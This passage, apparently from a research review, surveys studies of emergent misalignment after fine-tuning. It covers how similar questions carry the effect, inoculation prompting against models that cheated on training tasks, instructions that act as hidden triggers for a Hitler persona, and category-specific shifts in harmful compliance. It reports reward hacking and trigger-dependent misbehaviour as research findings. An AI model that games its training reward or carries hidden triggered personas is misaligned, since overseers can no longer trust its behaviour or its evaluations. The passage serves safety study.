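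Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to how the models represent questions. Before fine-tuning, the internal representations of test and training questions were almost as similar to each other as those of different training questions. Fine-tuning then shifted both sets of representations in similar directions, and the behaviour carried over to the test questions. Reducing the similarity during training lowered misalignment in most cases.

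A developer could measure this similarity before training, so it is a candidate predictor. It indicates which questions training will affect, but a person still has to judge whether the learned behaviour would be acceptable in answers to them. The developer also has to choose the right test questions. Once the team knew that privacy was at risk, adding 50 good examples about privacy brought misalignment down to its original level, whereas adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help.

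The team wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so these rates show what can happen rather than what usually happens. They found a smaller effect in Dolly, an existing dataset, from which they picked 391 harmless examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid for fear of a flat tyre. Training on these produced more unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391 random examples.

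### The same behaviour under different instructions

The instructions that accompany a rewarded behaviour can also change its wider effects. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of models that learned to cheat on their training tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using this technique, called inoculation prompting, in training its Claude models. Ordinary safety training with human feedback removed misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

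The reward favoured cheating with or without the new instruction, so a correlation between reward and cheating would not have predicted the difference. A defender of the direction view can reasonably reply that cheating with permission is not disobedient, so the same response now has a different safety score. But measuring direction then depends on judging what a response implies in its context, which no reward model does automatically.

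Dubiński and colleagues dispute how much inoculation prompting achieves, because in their experiments it often made the misbehaviour depend on particular prompts instead of removing it. One dataset mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. After normal training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. When the training data included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models did so rarely or never. But repeating the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona in a substantial share of answers.

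The teaching dataset that Nadaf used has a milder version of the problem. Earlier work had treated it as a safe control, and GPT-4.1 trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, while Anthropic's used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own responses and reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two differences separately by training models to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. When the training instruction was repeated at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's responses and 11.6% after learning from its own. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave them 3.1% of the time when its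 training data included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Inoculation may therefore work better in Anthropic's setting than in theirs, but none of these researchers has searched for hidden triggers after full reinforcement learning.

### Shifts that differ by category

Llama-3-8B became safer on some topics and less safe on others. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of variation in a much larger comparison, reported in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They gave 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, 92 of Gemma3-12B, and the two original models. An AI judge scored compliance from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the shift in each category as the change in average score from the original model.

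In many categories the fine-tuned models were riskier on average, as one would expect on the scalar view. For Qwen, the average increases were relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. But both families became safer on requests to infringe copyright. In many categories the standard deviation across models exceeded the average shift, so a developer could not infer much about a particular model from the average. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that no single global trend describes these changes adequately.

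The collection is not a random sample of fine-tuned models. Seventeen of the Qwen models come from one research group's series, and others have names that suggest safety training. The study also does not report K, so some of the spread among models could reflect how far each one moved. Distance alone would not easily explain why results on the copyright and cyberattack prompts shifted in opposite directions on average, though K could also differ between those two sets of prompts.

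A single value of ρ for a whole training run would hide such differences, so a developer needs a separate measurement for every harm of interest. Measurements on some harms may not help much with the rest. Yoshida and colleagues trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model report whether it has become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The add-on could use the model's internal activity after fine-tuning, so it had more information than any forecast made beforehand. On new models and four categories left out of its training, it was right 56.3% of the time for Qwen and 51.9% for Gemma, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer.
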